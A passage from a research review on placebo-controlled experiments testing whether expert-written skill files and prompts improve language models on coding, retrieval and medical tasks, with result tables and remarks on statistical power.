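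This is weak evidence about expert-written prompts, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the files and no one edited them. Many of the tasks also had little room for improvement. Without a file, the models passed 28 of the 56 tasks more than 80% of the time and 11 of them less than 30% of the time. Huang estimates that the study could have missed an effect of 1 to 3 points.

In İşcan's study, the small model did much better with any of the three added texts, and the Popperian headings alone did as well as the full procedure. The placebo, general advice on good coding, scored only 2.4 points below the full procedure. The confidence interval for that gap runs from −4.3 to +9.2 points, so the full procedure could still have a moderate advantage. Sonnet was too close to a perfect score for any prompt to help much.

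In the small model's figures, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts passes the tests, so a user would need those tests to pick out the right program. On a single attempt, the full skill raised the model's success rate from 5.5% to 37.2%, but İşcan did not collect single-attempt results for the headings or the placebo. The study also tests a reasoning path rather than supplied knowledge, because the skill contains a method of working and no programming facts.

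İşcan had registered the predictions in advance. In a pilot with seven problems, Sonnet's success rate was 14 points higher with the skill, but with 163 problems the difference was 0.6 points. For the small model, İşcan had predicted that eight attempts would beat one by at least 20 points. The difference was 19.5 points, so İşcan counted the prediction as a miss.

A model judge would have led to a very different conclusion. On a separate set of design tasks, it scored answers at 4.6 out of 20 without the skill and 14.4 with it. When İşcan gave the judge a dummy answer that contained the skill's labels but no code or procedure, it awarded 10 points.

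İşcan's *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested whether giving a small model information about its own errors helps it repair a program. The model had four attempts at each of 40 hard tasks.

| What the repair prompt contained | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Information about the errors, from a system that kept learning during the test | 10 |
| The same, from a system that did not keep learning | 7 |
| The same layout without information about the errors | 12 |
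| Errors from a different task | 8 |

İşcan decided in advance to credit the error information only if the learning system beat both the non-learning system and the placebos by set margins. The learning system beat the non-learning one by the required margin, but it solved fewer tasks than the version with no error information. In each comparison, the two systems' results differed on only six to eight tasks, so the study can't show that the information was useless. The study also checked programs against only the public tests for each task, and some of the programs might have failed a stricter check.

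A related study, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), shows how a poorly chosen comparison could mislead. Small models tried to repair programs after seeing either their failed code alone or the code with facts about what went wrong. Where the results differed, models given the facts did better in 21 cases and worse in 3. But the facts mainly offset the harm from showing the failed code. Models given both did no better than when they tried again without seeing the code or the facts.

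Content made a large difference in Sha and colleagues' study because the models could not have known it otherwise. The invented rules included custom checksums and number formats, and no model solved any task without them. For the last row of the table, the researchers took details such as reagent doses and sample sizes from 18 files based on published research. The models only had to find these values in the text, which was much easier than applying a guideline to a patient.

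The same researchers tested ordinary programming and data tasks that the models could mostly solve already. On these tasks, files found by keyword search did no better than irrelevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% of the tasks without a file, 83% with the files from the search and 84% with the irrelevant ones. The results for the invented rules were different, which is a good reason to sort questions by what the model already knows, because a single average over both kinds of task would depend mostly on how many of each the researchers included.

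Another approach is to keep the content fixed and change its presentation. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, rewrote the expert-written files for 30 SkillsBench tasks in four ways. They listed the procedures and constraints in each file before rewriting it, then checked that the new versions kept the essential ones. They ran each task five times per condition and averaged the runs, using the task as the unit of analysis.

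| Version of the skill file | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| General principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Procedure | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Procedure and a worked example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Detailed checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Having any of the files raised the pass rate by 18 to 36 points, while the differences between the rewritten versions were small and uncertain. With only 30 tasks, the study couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 8 to 16 points in its main comparisons, so it may have missed a real advantage of one format over another. It also didn't test a placebo file with no useful content, so it doesn't prove that the content produced the whole gain, but such a file seems unlikely to add 18 points or more on tasks like these.

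A placebo-controlled study can also detect a small effect of content. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) added headings to passages in a search system. The placebo headings were real headings taken from other documents, so they had the same format and similar length. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the correct headings scored higher than the placebo headings by 0.010 for Wikipedia articles and 0.016 for scientific papers. Both differences were statistically significant, but they apply to finding passages rather than answering questions.

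### Fields without a comparable experiment

Most of these studies involve code or data work, where a program can easily check thousands of results. There seem to be no published experiments in medicine, law or finance that compare an expert-written prompt with a placebo of equal length, delete or alter the expert prompt's facts, and test the model both with and without permission to abstain.

Afrasyab's medical study had some of the parts needed to separate knowledge from answer style. It included blind ratings by doctors and a prompt with headings but no abstention instruction. However, none of its prompts supplied medical knowledge.

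*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) tested role labels by having Qwen3.5-27B answer about 100 medical conversations with no role, as a specialist in the right field, or, as a control, as a specialist in another field. The researchers settled on their predictions before clinicians compared the answers without knowing the role. Leaving out ties, the clinicians preferred the answers without a role to those from the wrong specialist by 50 to 20, and to those from the right specialist by 41 to 23. These preferences don't show how many answers were wrong.

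Among the finance studies, FinCoT came closest to using a placebo when it tested diagrams from the wrong field. The Chinese law exam study had no placebo.

All these fields have questions that a program could grade, such as whether two drugs interact, when a deadline for a lawsuit passes, or how much a bond's price changes. An experiment could begin with those. Experts would still need to write the cases and grade the answers for questions that depend on judgment, such as whether a risk is worth taking for a particular patient.
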